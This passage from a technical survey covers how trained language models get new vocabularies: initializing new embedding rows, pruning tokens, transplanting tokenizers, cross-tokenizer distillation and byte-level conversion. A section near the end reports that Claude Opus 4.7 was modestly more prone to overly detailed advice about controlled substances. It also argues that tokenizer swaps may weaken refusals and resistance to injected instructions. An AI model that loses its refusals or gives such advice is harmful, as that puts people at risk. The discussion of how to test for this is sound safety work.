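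Another weakness of the mean of all is that every new token starts at practically the same point. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) uses this method for Amharic and Tigrinya and relies on later training to separate the tokens, which may not fully succeed. In *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) added tokens that stand for items in a catalogue, such as job candidates or clothes. These tokens have no spelling, so there are no pieces to average. After fine-tuning from the mean of all, the new vectors still varied in only a few directions.

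Chen and colleagues therefore first trained only the new rows, on pairs of codes and written descriptions. On a recruitment task, their model's top five candidates included 22% more good matches than those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Their model also trained for 16,000 more steps, so the better starting point may not account for the whole gain.

### NVIDIA's comparison for Hindi

Joshi and colleagues tested more than 20 ways to fill the new rows in Nemotron. They measured the loss on Hindi text before further training and after 50 steps (about 420 million tokens, half of them Hindi). All the versions share one vocabulary, so their losses per token are comparable.

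One variation weights each piece by its number of characters. "Interferon" has pieces of five, three and two letters, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the vector becomes (5.1, 4.2). Another rescales the averaged vector to the typical length of the model's existing Hindi vectors. If that length were 10, (3, 4) would become (6, 8). The table shows some of the results.

| Input rows | Output rows | Initial loss | Loss after 50 steps |
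|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all | Mean of all | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Mean of existing Hindi tokens | Mean of existing Hindi tokens | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| Mix of similar Hindi tokens (FOCUS) | Mix of similar Hindi tokens (FOCUS) | 7.55 | 3.28 |
| Mean of pieces | Mean of pieces | 7.50 | 2.81 |
| Pieces weighted by length | Pieces weighted by length | 7.22 | 2.82 |
| Mean of pieces, rescaled | Mean of pieces, rescaled | 17.62 | 2.91 |
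| Longest piece, rescaled | Mean of pieces | 7.25 | 3.03 |
| Mean of pieces, rescaled | Mean of pieces | 7.37 | 2.75 |
| Mean of pieces, rescaled | Pieces weighted by length | 7.26 | 2.72 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the pieces at all. FOCUS, which finds similar tokens using separate word vectors, did worse than a plain average of the pieces. It is related to the sparse reconstruction used to replace whole tokenizers.

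The remaining gains come from treating the input and output matrices differently. Rescaling helps at the input, where it restores the length that averaging removes. At the output, longer rows produce more extreme scores, so the 25,600 new tokens distort the softmax much as Hewitt's row of zeros did. Weighting by length helped at the output but hurt slightly at the input.

The initial loss is a poor guide to these differences because it doesn't measure how quickly training can improve the rows. Rescaling both matrices gave the highest initial loss, but after 50 steps that version was ahead of FOCUS. Copying the longest piece into the input row gave one of the lowest initial losses but a poor final result. One likely reason is that new words with the same longest piece begin with identical input vectors. Joshi and colleagues found that the ranking was stable by step 50, so they recommend a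 short trial of each candidate. Each trial takes less than 1% of the compute for their full run.

The default method, which initializes new tokens with the mean of all existing embeddings, needed about 321 steps to reach the loss that the best method reached in 50. On MILU, a test of knowledge in Indian languages, the best method scored 57.0% in Hindi after 500 steps, while the default scored 56.4% after 3,500. The gap shrank from 25 points at step 500 to 6 at step 3,500, so good initialization matters most when the training budget is small.

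After training on roughly 50 billion tokens, half of them English to limit forgetting, the extended model scored 63.8% in Hindi and 74.4% in English, compared with 63.6% and 74.8% for the original. The Hindi test also ran 24.5% faster. The study covers one language and one model, and the leading methods differ by only a few hundredths, so the evidence for using the pieces is much stronger than the evidence for any particular weighting.

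### Self-distillation

Averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces can miss the word's meaning completely. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of "palatable", which a tokenizer may split into "pal", "at" and "able". None of these pieces has anything to do with taste. The word's meaning isn't in the embedding matrix because it appears only after the model's early layers have combined the pieces.

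Their method takes it from the layers instead. The original model reads a passage with the word in pieces, and a copy reads the same passage with the new token. The program then adjusts the new input row to minimize

average over later positions of ‖ state(new token) − state(pieces) ‖²

where "state" is the vector that the last layer computes at a position after the word. All other weights stay fixed. With at most 25 short passages per token, one processor can prepare 2,500 tokens in under ten minutes.

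Dobler and colleagues added frequent medical words to eight models and tested them on medical questions. They also asked the models to define the new words, and a larger model judged the definitions.

| Starting values | Medical questions | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Original tokens | 66.5% | 95.8% |
| Random | 57.5% | 0.1% |
| Mean of pieces | 60.8% | 18.6% |
| Next-token training of the new rows | 63.0% | 59.4% |
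| Distillation with some next-token training | 64.7% | 83.3% |

The definitions show much more damage than the multiple-choice questions do, because a model can often choose the right option even when it doesn't understand one of the words. Multiple-choice scores alone would therefore make the mean of pieces look nearly adequate.

Distillation can't train the output row, because the original model has no score for the new token. Dobler and colleagues use ordinary next-token training for that. Without it, Llama 3.2 3B, which uses the same matrix for input and output, defined none of the words correctly. The norm of one new row had grown so large that the model always generated that token. The instruction-tuned version did not fail this way. Linder (2025), in *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization*, starts the output row of a new token such as "numpy" as a copy of the row for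 its first piece, "num". This makes sense because a model about to write "numpy" in the old tokens would have given "num" a high score.

### Matching attention

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, also use the original model as the teacher, but they compare what happens inside an attention layer. For the token at position *i*, attention computes a weighted sum over that token and the earlier ones:

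output(*i*) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is a vector computed from token *j*, and the weight *a*ᵢⱼ sets how much of it position *i* receives. Each term is the influence of one token on another. The two models split the text into different tokens, so their terms don't match one to one.

The method solves this by cutting the text into the shortest segments whose boundaries fall between tokens in both versions. It then adds up the influence of all the tokens in a segment:

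*s*(*i*, *k*) = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, summed over the tokens *j* in segment *k*

In "interferon treatment", the old model may pass information from three pieces to "treatment", while the new one passes it from a single token. Training adjusts the new token's row until its influence is close to the combined influence of the three pieces. The objective averages the mismatch over every pair of segments, where *m* is the number of segments and position *i* now means the last token of segment *i*:

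loss = 2 ÷ [*m*(*m* + 1)] × Σᵢ Σₖ≤ᵢ mismatch[ *s*(*i*, *k*), *s*′(*i*, *k*) ]

Only the new input rows change. The program also needs to run only the lower layers, which saves time and memory.

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl added over 80,000 tokens to Google's Gemma 3 12B to help it handle Ukrainian better. They started from FOCUS vectors and trained on about 240 million tokens for seven hours, comparing the models at layer 12 of 34. The first column of results below averages two multiple-choice tests, and the second averages translation and summarization scores.

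| Method | Training time | Multiple choice | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 78.18 | 12.68 |
| FOCUS only | none | 42.96 | 2.07 |
| FOCUS, then next-token training | 7 h | 73.78 | 8.72 |
| Token Distillation | 8 h 20 min | 71.06 | 6.68 |
| Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer | 7 h | 77.27 | 11.81 |

Guessing would score 25 on the multiple-choice tests, so the model recovered about 98% of its original margin over guessing, compared with 92% for next-token training. Scores for generated text averaged 93% of the original, but the results were uneven. On one set of long documents, translation into English improved slightly, from 26.3 to 27.9, while translation into Ukrainian fell from 14.4 to 8.7. Writing Ukrainian depends on the output rows, which in Gemma are the input rows reused. Token Distillation scored zero on the same translations into Ukrainian, probably for the same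 reason.

Results were weaker in two smaller models, each adapted to Arabic, German, Japanese and Swahili. Generated-text scores fell from 10.8 to 6.1 in Gemma 3 4B and from 13.4 to 8.9 in Qwen3 4B. The original model's ability also limits what the method can achieve. Qwen3 4B answered only 45% of questions about Swahili texts correctly before the change and 42% after it. A better vocabulary reduces the computation needed to process a language, but the model still has to learn the language from text.

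### Training the rest of the model

Developers who want to avoid any loss in performance train for much longer. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* describes how Liquid AI doubled the vocabulary of an 8-billion-weight model, from about 65,000 tokens to 128,000. Each new token's embedding started as the mean of the embeddings of the old tokens that spelled it out. The average benchmark score fell by 5.8 points at the swap. The team first trained only the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens, which recovered 4.8 points. They then trained all the weights on another 400 billion tokens, and the model matched or exceeded the original. The combined 1 trillion tokens is about 3% of the 35 trillion that the model had already processed. Some of the recovery may come from the extra data rather than from adapting to the vocabulary.

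The order of the two stages mattered, because training everything at once made the parts of the model that already worked worse. During the first stage, the team froze the rows copied from the old vocabulary, since those rows otherwise drifted from values that suited the fixed model body. Dobler and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale: training all the embeddings on next-token prediction scored lower than leaving the mean-of-pieces embeddings untrained.

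In the second stage, a mostly English text mixture preserved multiple-choice scores but lowered scores on tasks that required writing, and a more multilingual mixture fixed this. The new tokenizer needs 2.4 times fewer tokens for Hindi and 4 times fewer for Thai. Liquid AI estimates that the model writes Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai between 2.2 and 3.7 times faster per character on phones and similar devices.

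These savings depend on the model using the new tokens when it generates text, since it can still build every word from the old tokens. Herold and colleagues checked this in eBay's model after further training. It used the new tokens about 98% of the time in texts of 15 words or more, and 95% of the time in shorter ones. Its scores on general and retail tasks were almost unchanged.

### Removing unused tokens

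Vocabularies can also be too large. In *The Vocabulary Tax*, Singkul (2026) calculates that Gemma 4 E2B, a small model for phones, stores 1.93 gigabytes of rows that no Thai or English text can use. Deleting a row is simpler than adding one because the remaining rows keep their trained values. The softmax then divides the probability among fewer tokens.

A common method of removing tokens keeps only those that occur in a sample of the user's text, which can break the merges that build other tokens. Suppose a tokenizer builds "est" by first merging "e" and "s", and "es" never appears by itself in the sample. The method deletes "es", so the tokenizer can no longer form "est", even though the embedding row for "est" remains. Across 22 languages and four types of tokenizer, Singkul found that this typically left 5% of the kept rows unreachable. The tokenization of new text changed about twice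 as often as the usual check indicated. Keeping every token that a kept token is built from fixes the problem and typically increases the number of rows by 5.9%.

Singkul also estimates how much new text the smaller tokenizer will split differently, using only the sample:

estimated share = (tokens seen exactly once in the sample) ÷ (all tokens in the sample)

If 800 tokens in a sample of 100,000 appear only once, about 0.8% of the tokens in new text from the same kind of source will probably be missing from the vocabulary. In tests on six small models and 11 languages, whenever this estimate met the 1% target, engineers could typically remove about 90% of the rows, and the loss in bits per character rose by at most 2%.

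Purason and colleagues protect the merges differently, by deleting only tokens that no other token is built from, starting with the rarest. They removed 80,000 of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B without a noticeable loss in Estonian or English performance. As they removed more tokens, translation quality fell before multiple-choice scores did. *VocabTailor* (2025) criticizes all fixed selections like this because they discard tokens that a later task may need, and proposes choosing the vocabulary separately for each task.

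Pruning can also make room for new tokens. Purason and colleagues replaced 16,000 rarely used tokens in two small Llama 3.2 models with Estonian ones, so the matrices stayed the same size. Training on the same English and Estonian text then took 26% less time than with the old vocabulary. The 1-billion-weight model did about as well as one trained with the old vocabulary, while the 3-billion-weight model was slightly worse at translating into Estonian and answering questions about Estonian texts.

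## Replacing the whole tokenizer

Adding and removing tokens leaves most of a vocabulary in place, but some projects need a different tokenizer altogether. A developer may want two models to share a tokenizer so that engineers can distil one into the other by the usual formula, average their predictions, or have a small model draft text that a larger one checks several tokens at a time. A developer may also want a tokenizer built for program code or for a different mix of languages.

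A full swap leaves tens of thousands of tokens without trained rows. It also affects the tokens that both vocabularies contain, because the new tokenizer may use them in different places. To isolate this effect, Minixhofer and colleagues kept GPT-2's vocabulary and embeddings and changed only the rule for splitting text into tokens. The loss rose from 0.930 to 1.005 bits per character. Copying a shared token's row, as most methods do, is therefore a reasonable starting point but not necessarily the best one.

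### Predicting the new rows with a second network

Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer (Minixhofer et al.) uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. To create a row for "flowerbeds", the method splits the word with the old tokenizer into "flower", "bed" and "s" and looks up their old embeddings. The hypernetwork takes these embeddings in order and produces one input row and one output row. It serves the same purpose as averaging the embeddings, but it learns how to combine them.

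The hypernetwork is trained on a new, invented tokenizer at every step. The program counts all the short strings in a pool of recent texts, adds random noise to the counts and makes a vocabulary from the highest-scoring strings. The hypernetwork produces embeddings for this vocabulary, and the language model uses them to predict the texts. The program then updates the hypernetwork to reduce the prediction error, leaving the language model fixed. After 200,000 steps, the hypernetwork can supply embeddings for a real tokenizer that was not used in its training.

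Mistral-7B kept most of its ability on English tests after the move to GPT-2's tokenizer. Minixhofer and colleagues also gave it the tokenizer of StarCoder, a model for program code, which needs about 10% fewer tokens for code. The share of programming tasks it solved fell from 28.1% to 23.2%, then recovered to 27.6% after training on 800 million tokens. With its original tokenizer, the model scored 26.7% after the same training, so the swap caused no measurable loss once the model had been trained further.

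Swapping in tokenizers built for a single language worked less well. On a translated version of MMLU, Mistral-7B's score fell from 51.6% to 43.7% in German and from 49.9% to 35.1% in Russian. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model kept about 40% of its margin over guessing in Russian, though the Russian text took 47% fewer tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues expect further training to close the gap in scores but did not test that.

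A hypernetwork trained for a base model also works for the assistants made from it, because post-training barely changes the embeddings. For Mistral-7B, the average cosine similarity between embeddings before and after post-training was 98.6%. On MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations from 1 to 10, the assistant's score fell from 7.33 to 6.56 after a swap to GPT-2's tokenizer. Minixhofer and colleagues then trained the base model on 800 million tokens with the new tokenizer, copied the resulting embeddings into the assistant, and added half of the change in the base model's body to the assistant's body. This raised the score to only 6.82, so the loss in conversation quality was harder to undo than the loss on English knowledge tests.

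### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, compute embeddings for the new tokens without a hypernetwork. They take the tokenizer from a donor model, which already has a trained embedding for every token. These embeddings can't be copied into the base model because the two models arrange their vectors differently and may use different numbers of dimensions. But the models share many tokens. The method expresses each new token's donor embedding as a weighted sum of the donor's embeddings for shared tokens, then applies the same weights to the base model's embeddings for those tokens.

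Let *v* be the donor's embedding of the new token, *d*ⱼ the donor's embedding of shared token *j*, and *b*ⱼ the base model's embedding of the same shared token. The method looks for coefficients *x*ⱼ, at most *k* of them different from zero, such that

*v* ≈ Σⱼ *x*ⱼ *d*ⱼ

and then sets

*e*(new) = Σⱼ *x*ⱼ *b*ⱼ

Checking every possible set of *k* tokens would take far too long. Orthogonal matching pursuit, an established technique from signal processing, builds the set one token at a time:

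1. The program starts with an empty set and a remainder *r* = *v*.
2. It finds the shared token with the largest absolute value of *r* · *d*ⱼ and adds it to the set.
3. It recalculates the coefficients of all tokens in the set to minimize ‖ *v* − Σⱼ *x*ⱼ *d*ⱼ ‖².
4. It sets *r* to the part of *v* that the sum still misses, *v* − Σⱼ *x*ⱼ *d*ⱼ.
5. It returns to step 2 until the set has *k* tokens.

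Suppose the new token is "physician", with the invented donor embedding (2, 1), and the shared tokens are "medicine" (1, 0), "building" (0, 1) and "hospital" (0.8, 0.6). The calculation below uses *k* = 2.

| Round | *r* · medicine | *r* · building | *r* · hospital | Token added | Coefficients | New remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | hospital | hospital 2.2 | (0.24, −0.32) |
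| 2 | 0.24 | −0.32 | 0 | building | hospital 2.5, building −0.5 | (0, 0) |

The coefficient of "hospital" changes in the second round because step 3 recalculates all the coefficients. Recalculating them also leaves the remainder at right angles to every token already chosen, so the product for "hospital" is zero and the program never picks the same token twice. If the base model's embeddings are (2, 0, 4) for "hospital" and (0, 2, 2) for "building", the new row is 2.5 × (2, 0, 4) − 0.5 × (0, 2, 2) = (5, −1, 9). The base model's vectors can have three numbers while the donor's have two because only the coefficients pass from one model to the other.

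Real sums can include less closely related words. With *k* = 8, the sum for the Chinese word for "expert" in Qwen 2.5 includes "experts" (0.166), "expert" (0.163), "Scientists" (0.125) and the Chinese word for "teacher" (0.119), but also the Chinese word for "assets" (0.098).

The transfer would be exact if the base model's embeddings were a rotated copy of the donor's. If a rotation *U* turns every *d*ⱼ into *b*ⱼ, then

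*U* *v* ≈ Σⱼ *x*ⱼ *U* *d*ⱼ = Σⱼ *x*ⱼ *b*ⱼ = *e*(new)

Earlier research found that separately trained embeddings often match approximately in this way. Goddard and Fernandes Neto rely on test results rather than a proof that this always holds.

With *k* = 32, the method computed about 41,000 new rows in 74 seconds on one processor. Training a hypernetwork for the same model, which has 1 billion weights, took 39 hours on eight processors. The method's drawback is that it needs a donor already trained with the desired tokenizer, so a developer can't use it for a tokenizer made from scratch.

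### Results without further training

Goddard and Fernandes Neto put Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens into Mistral NeMo 12B, which already had about 71,000 of those tokens. They also put Mistral NeMo's vocabulary into Qwen 2.5 7B. The table compares their method, with *k* = 64, to starting every missing token's embedding at the mean of all the old embeddings. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

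| Swap | Test | Original | Matching pursuit | Mean of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 vocabulary in Mistral NeMo 12B | MMLU | 64.5% | 62.2% | 59.4% |
| | XNLI | 43.7% | 37.8% | 36.9% |
| | GSM8K | 55.9% | 14.6% | 5.2% |
| Mistral NeMo vocabulary in Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 72.0% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| | XNLI | 43.4% | 37.7% | 35.6% |
| | GSM8K | 82.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |

On MMLU, Mistral NeMo kept 94% of its margin over guessing, even though the calculation takes minutes at most. On XNLI, both models lost more than half of their margin. The drop in raw score looks moderate only because the test has three options, so guessing already scores 33.3%. English tests understate the damage from these swaps, because most common English words are in both vocabularies and keep their old embedding rows.

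Goddard and Fernandes Neto also put Qwen 2.5's vocabulary into a 1-billion-weight Llama model, where the overlap was larger. Matching pursuit and filling the missing rows with zeros both scored 36.4% on MMLU, compared with 36.7% for the original model, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the reconstructed rows. In the same comparison, the hypernetwork scored 26.3% and the older method FOCUS 27.0%, both close to guessing. The comparison doesn't include the mean of pieces, a simpler method that needs no donor and did better than FOCUS in NVIDIA's Hindi tests, so it is still unknown whether matching pursuit beats it.

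### When the tokenizers split numbers differently

GSM8K scores collapsed because the two tokenizers split numbers differently. Llama 3 groups digits in threes and has 1,110 number tokens, one for every string of one, two or three digits. Mistral NeMo gives each digit its own token, so it has only ten. Matching pursuit had to build the other 1,100 from unrelated tokens, and the resulting vectors apparently lack whatever structure the model uses for arithmetic. After such swaps, models often gave single-digit answers to problems whose answers have several digits.

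The swap into Qwen 2.5 tests this explanation, since Qwen and Mistral NeMo both split numbers into single digits. GSM8K fell only from 82.6% to 78.0%. The pair wasn't easier overall, since the loss on XNLI was as large as before and the loss on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, was larger (22% of the original score, compared with 16%). Matching pursuit contributed little to the good GSM8K result, since the mean of all did at least as well. GSM8K performance held up because the ten digits kept their original rows.

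Poor vectors for number tokens are probably only part of the problem. When the Llama model was given Qwen's vocabulary, no number rows had to be reconstructed, because Qwen's only number tokens are the ten single digits and Llama already had them. Its GSM8K score still fell from 6.8% to 1.4%, and the result was the same whether the other missing rows came from matching pursuit, the mean or zeros. The model had good rows for "1", "2" and "3" but had learned arithmetic on tokens such as "123". This is weak evidence because the starting score was so low, but it suggests that arithmetic in the model body also depends on how the tokenizer groups digits.

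Further training might restore the lost ability, but the published results are inconclusive. Goddard and Fernandes Neto trained the altered Llama model on 2 billion tokens of English web text. Its MMLU score rose to 37.3%, slightly above the original model's, and its loss fell from 0.716 to 0.673 bits per byte, close to the original 0.661. They write that a small amount of training helps with sensitive tasks such as GSM8K, but their table of results after the training omits GSM8K. The XNLI score had fallen from 40.9% to 34.3% when the tokenizer was replaced, and after the training it was 33.9%, about the level of guessing, so training on English alone evidently didn't help with the other languages.

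Developers can avoid much of the trouble by choosing a new tokenizer that groups digits the way the old one does. Where that isn't possible, Goddard and Fernandes Neto suggest treating number tokens separately, which they leave to future work.

### Relearning the embeddings

The older approach is to freeze the model's body and train only the new embedding rows. In 2020, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama used it to move a model trained on English to other languages, learning the new embeddings from text in the new language. This works to the extent that the body's computations don't depend on a particular language or vocabulary. It also preserves what the body has learned. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, Marchisio and colleagues later found that running only some of the model's layers is enough to learn the new embeddings, so training takes less compute.

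*ReTok* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to more recent models. The team added Chinese tokens to Llama 3's tokenizer, which cut the number of tokens needed for Chinese text by about 25%, and put the new tokenizer in three models. They copied the embedding rows of tokens that the old and new vocabularies shared, and set each remaining row to the mean of the rows for the old tokens that make up the new one. They then trained only the input and output embedding matrices, on public Chinese, English and code data.

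| Model | Average of nine tests | GSM8K | CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 33.5 → 33.2 | 13.0 → 8.6 | 45.6 → 41.3 |
| Aquila2 7B | 39.2 → 37.7 | 8.0 → 6.4 | 49.9 → 41.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.1 → 55.4 | 50.0 → 51.4 | 50.7 → 46.4 |

The average scores barely changed, but some individual scores changed more. Llama 3's new tokenizer only extends the old one, and the model's mathematics score held up. Qwen had to switch from single digits to groups of three, and it lost a third of its GSM8K score even after training. This loss is consistent with the digit problem, although a training mixture with little mathematics may also have contributed.

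All three models scored lower on the Chinese test than before, even though the new tokenizer was meant for Chinese. Gu and colleagues suspect that their data contained too little Chinese. Since the body was frozen, the knowledge should still be in the model, but the new Chinese rows probably don't yet give full access to it. If so, training on more Chinese text would fix this.

Developers can also prepare a model for a later swap. In 2023, Yihong Chen, Marchisio and colleagues proposed "active forgetting", which resets the embeddings to new random values at regular intervals during pretraining but keeps the body. A body that relies on one particular set of embeddings does badly after each reset, so training favours a body that works with many sets. Models trained this way later learned embeddings for a new language faster. The resets had increased their plasticity, meaning how much they could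 learn from a fixed amount of training.

However, the developer has to decide to use active forgetting before pretraining starts, so it can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Minixhofer and colleagues note that it could be combined with their hypernetwork, but they did not try this.

### Distillation across tokenizers

Next-token training teaches a model to predict whatever text the engineer has available, which may be worse than the model's original training data. Distillation from the original model provides a more suitable target, but the usual formula requires both models to have the same vocabulary.

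*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) surveys several ways around this. One method sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and matches them by rank, ignoring which token each probability belongs to. Another, MinED, pairs tokens and positions by how similar their spellings are. Dual-space distillation (DSKD) trains an extra component that translates between the two models' internal vectors. All of these are approximations, and engineers normally combine them with next-token training.

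Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti developed a more direct comparison in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025). Their method splits the same text with both tokenizers and looks for chunks that begin and end at a token boundary in both versions. The probability of a chunk is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the original model gives "inter" a probability of 0.5, "fer" 0.8 and "on" 1.0, then "interferon" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.4. If the altered model has a single token for the word and gives it a probability of 0.2, training should raise that to 0.4.

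A full comparison would also need the probabilities of all the other chunks that could have come next, and there are infinitely many. The method therefore distinguishes only two outcomes, that this chunk comes next or that something else does. With *p* for the original model's probability of a chunk and *q* for the altered model's, a simple version of the objective is

loss = Σ over chunks { *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)] }

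In the example, this is 0.4 × log 2 + 0.6 × log 0.75, or about 0.105 with natural logarithms. The loss is zero when *p* and *q* are equal.

Tokenization bias complicates the comparison, because the two models' tokens carry different information about what comes next. The program corrects for this by multiplying each chunk's probability by the probability that a space or another word boundary comes next. The two models' probabilities then refer to the same event, the chunk appearing as a complete word or group of words. The program skips chunks for which a boundary is very unlikely.

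The simplification makes the training signal less detailed, because it provides one number per chunk instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* points out that this number doesn't specify which tokens should receive the remaining probability. Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti partly compensate with an optional second objective that matches the two models' internal vectors at the ends of chunks.

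When the new vocabulary is a subset of the old one, an algorithm in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) computes the exact probabilities that the original model implies for the new tokens. The work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. This would suit a model with a pruned vocabulary. For other vocabularies, the exact calculation is slower, and the paper also offers a faster approximation.

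### Costs and scores of distillation

Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti moved two small assistant models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, to the tokenizer of Qwen 2. They trained on about 600 million tokens of example instructions and responses, adjusting the body only through small added matrices (LoRA). Llama's average score on seven tests fell from 59.3 to 58.6 with likelihood matching alone and to 55.7 with next-token training alone. Gemma's fell from 58.0 to 55.1 and 51.6, respectively. Adding next-token training to likelihood matching made the results slightly worse for both models, which supports the view that the original model provides a better training signal than the text does.

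Llama's remaining loss was mostly on Chinese exam questions, where its score fell from 40.2 to 33.3. The swap also changed Llama's number tokens from groups of three digits to single digits, but none of the seven tests is mainly about arithmetic. The averages therefore can't show whether distillation repairs the damage that Goddard and Fernandes Neto found.

Once the models shared a tokenizer, the researchers averaged their predictions with those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The three models together scored 60.8, compared with 59.3 for the best of the original models. Llama 3.1 8B, a single model of about the same total size, scored 66.5. A tokenizer swap can be used to combine models, but in this case a single larger model was a better use of the memory.

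*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' byte predictions instead. The method first converts the original model's predictions into probabilities for each next byte, much as ByteSampler does. It then adds ten small layers to the altered model, which predict up to ten bytes of the next token from the model's final vector. The altered model learns to match the original's byte probabilities while also training on ordinary next-token and next-byte prediction. After training, the researchers remove the ten layers, which leaves a normal token model.

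Singh and colleagues repeated the Llama swap with their own method and several earlier ones. The table shows their results alongside those Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti reported for the same swap. IFEval, one of the tests, checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count.

| Method | MMLU, 2025 tests | IFEval, 2025 tests | MMLU, 2026 tests | IFEval, 2026 tests |
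|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 3B | 62.4 | 76.6 | 60.5 | 66.3 |
| Next-token training | 60.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 26.7 |
| MinED | 60.9 | 71.0 | 58.2 | 62.8 |
| Likelihood matching with next-token training | 61.8 | 74.1 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| Likelihood matching alone | 61.6 | 76.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Byte-level distillation | not tested | not tested | 58.3 | 30.6 |

Byte-level distillation preserved knowledge about as well as the other methods but lost more than half of the IFEval score. A likely reason is that the new output layer learns only from the next-token task, while the original model's byte probabilities train only the ten temporary layers and, through them, the body. Consistent with this, the IFEval result is close to that of plain next-token training.

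The two sets of results also differ on the older methods. Next-token training kept 86% of the IFEval score in the 2025 tests but 40% in the 2026 tests, with the same model, tokenizer and dataset, so details of the training setup, such as which parts of the model's body the engineers adjusted, must matter a great deal. Singh and colleagues did not test likelihood matching alone, the version that had preserved instruction following best. They conclude that no existing method is consistently best. The methods score similarly on knowledge tests, so the choice between them depends mainly on behaviour those tests don't measure.

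### The new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7

At least one leading commercial model has changed its tokenizer between minor versions. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 as a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6, with an updated tokenizer that Anthropic said improves how the model processes text. The same input produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content, so it can cost up to 35% more at the unchanged price per token. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently overall on an internal coding test.

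The programmer Simon Willison compared the two versions with Anthropic's token-counting service (Willison, 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). The system prompt for Anthropic's chat product took 7,335 tokens with the new tokenizer instead of 5,039, an increase of 46%, while a text-heavy 30-page document took only 8% more. Most swaps that researchers describe aim for fewer tokens, so Anthropic must have had another reason, but it has not explained what the new tokenizer does better.

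The announcement doesn't describe how Anthropic made the change. Latent Space's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), a news roundup, collected guesses from outside observers. Some thought Anthropic had pretrained a new base model, others that it had swapped the old model's tokenizer and continued training, and others that it had distilled Opus 4.7 from the larger Claude Mythos. Liquid AI doubled the vocabulary of a finished model, so a new tokenizer doesn't prove that the base model is new, although one observer argued that it does. But the higher benchmark scores of Opus 4.7 don't prove that Anthropic did something similar, and without details of the training the case can't count as a successful repair.

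### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Anthropic described Opus 4.7's safety profile as similar to Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.7 was better at resisting instructions that attackers hid in its input, but modestly more prone to giving overly detailed advice about controlled substances. These comparisons reflect everything that changed between the versions, so they can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer.

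The main experiments on the hypernetwork, matching pursuit, ReTok, likelihood matching and byte-level distillation also don't test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after a tokenizer swap. Goddard and Fernandes Neto warn that a swap can carry a model's biases and safety flaws into new languages. They urge users to evaluate the altered model before deploying it, but they don't report such an evaluation themselves.

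There are reasons to expect some damage to refusal. Like instruction following, refusal comes largely from post-training, and the instruction-following scores above ranged from almost unchanged to less than half of the original. A model also learns to refuse requests that are split into familiar tokens and placed between special markers for the user's turn and its own. A swap changes how every request is split, and engineers must decide whether to keep the old markers or adopt those of the new tokenizer. A model could become worse at refusing and still score well on MMLU, as happened with instruction following in byte-level distillation.

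The training method probably matters too. Distillation can teach the altered model the original's refusals, but only if the training text includes requests that the original would refuse. Next-token training on ordinary web text provides no examples of those refusals. Testing the model on the same harmful requests before and after a swap would take little compute compared with the training itself, and would show how much its refusal rate changed.

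## Converting a trained model to read bytes

Engineers can also remove the word pieces and have the model read and write bytes. There are only 256 possible bytes, so the model needs no learned vocabulary, and it receives the spelling of every word directly. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

English text has more than four bytes per token, so a body that runs once per byte has over four times as many steps to compute as one that runs once per token. To reduce this computation, many byte models group bytes into patches, use small extra layers to turn each patch into one vector, and run the body once per patch. Engineers have converted trained models both with and without patches.

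### The parts of Bolmo

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted two models from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 1B, into byte models with patches. They kept each model's body and replaced most of what surrounds it.

1. Each byte gets a vector from a small table. The model adds the old embedding of the longest original token that ends at that byte, so the "r" in "Hello wor" might get the embedding of " wor".
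2. A small encoder, with one recurrent layer that reads the bytes in order, adds information from earlier bytes to each vector.
3. A boundary predictor decides after which bytes a patch ends.
4. The vector of the last byte in a patch becomes the vector of the whole patch.
5. The body, made of Olmo's original layers, processes the patches as if they were tokens.
6. A decoder with four recurrent layers combines the body's latest output with the byte vectors and predicts the next byte.

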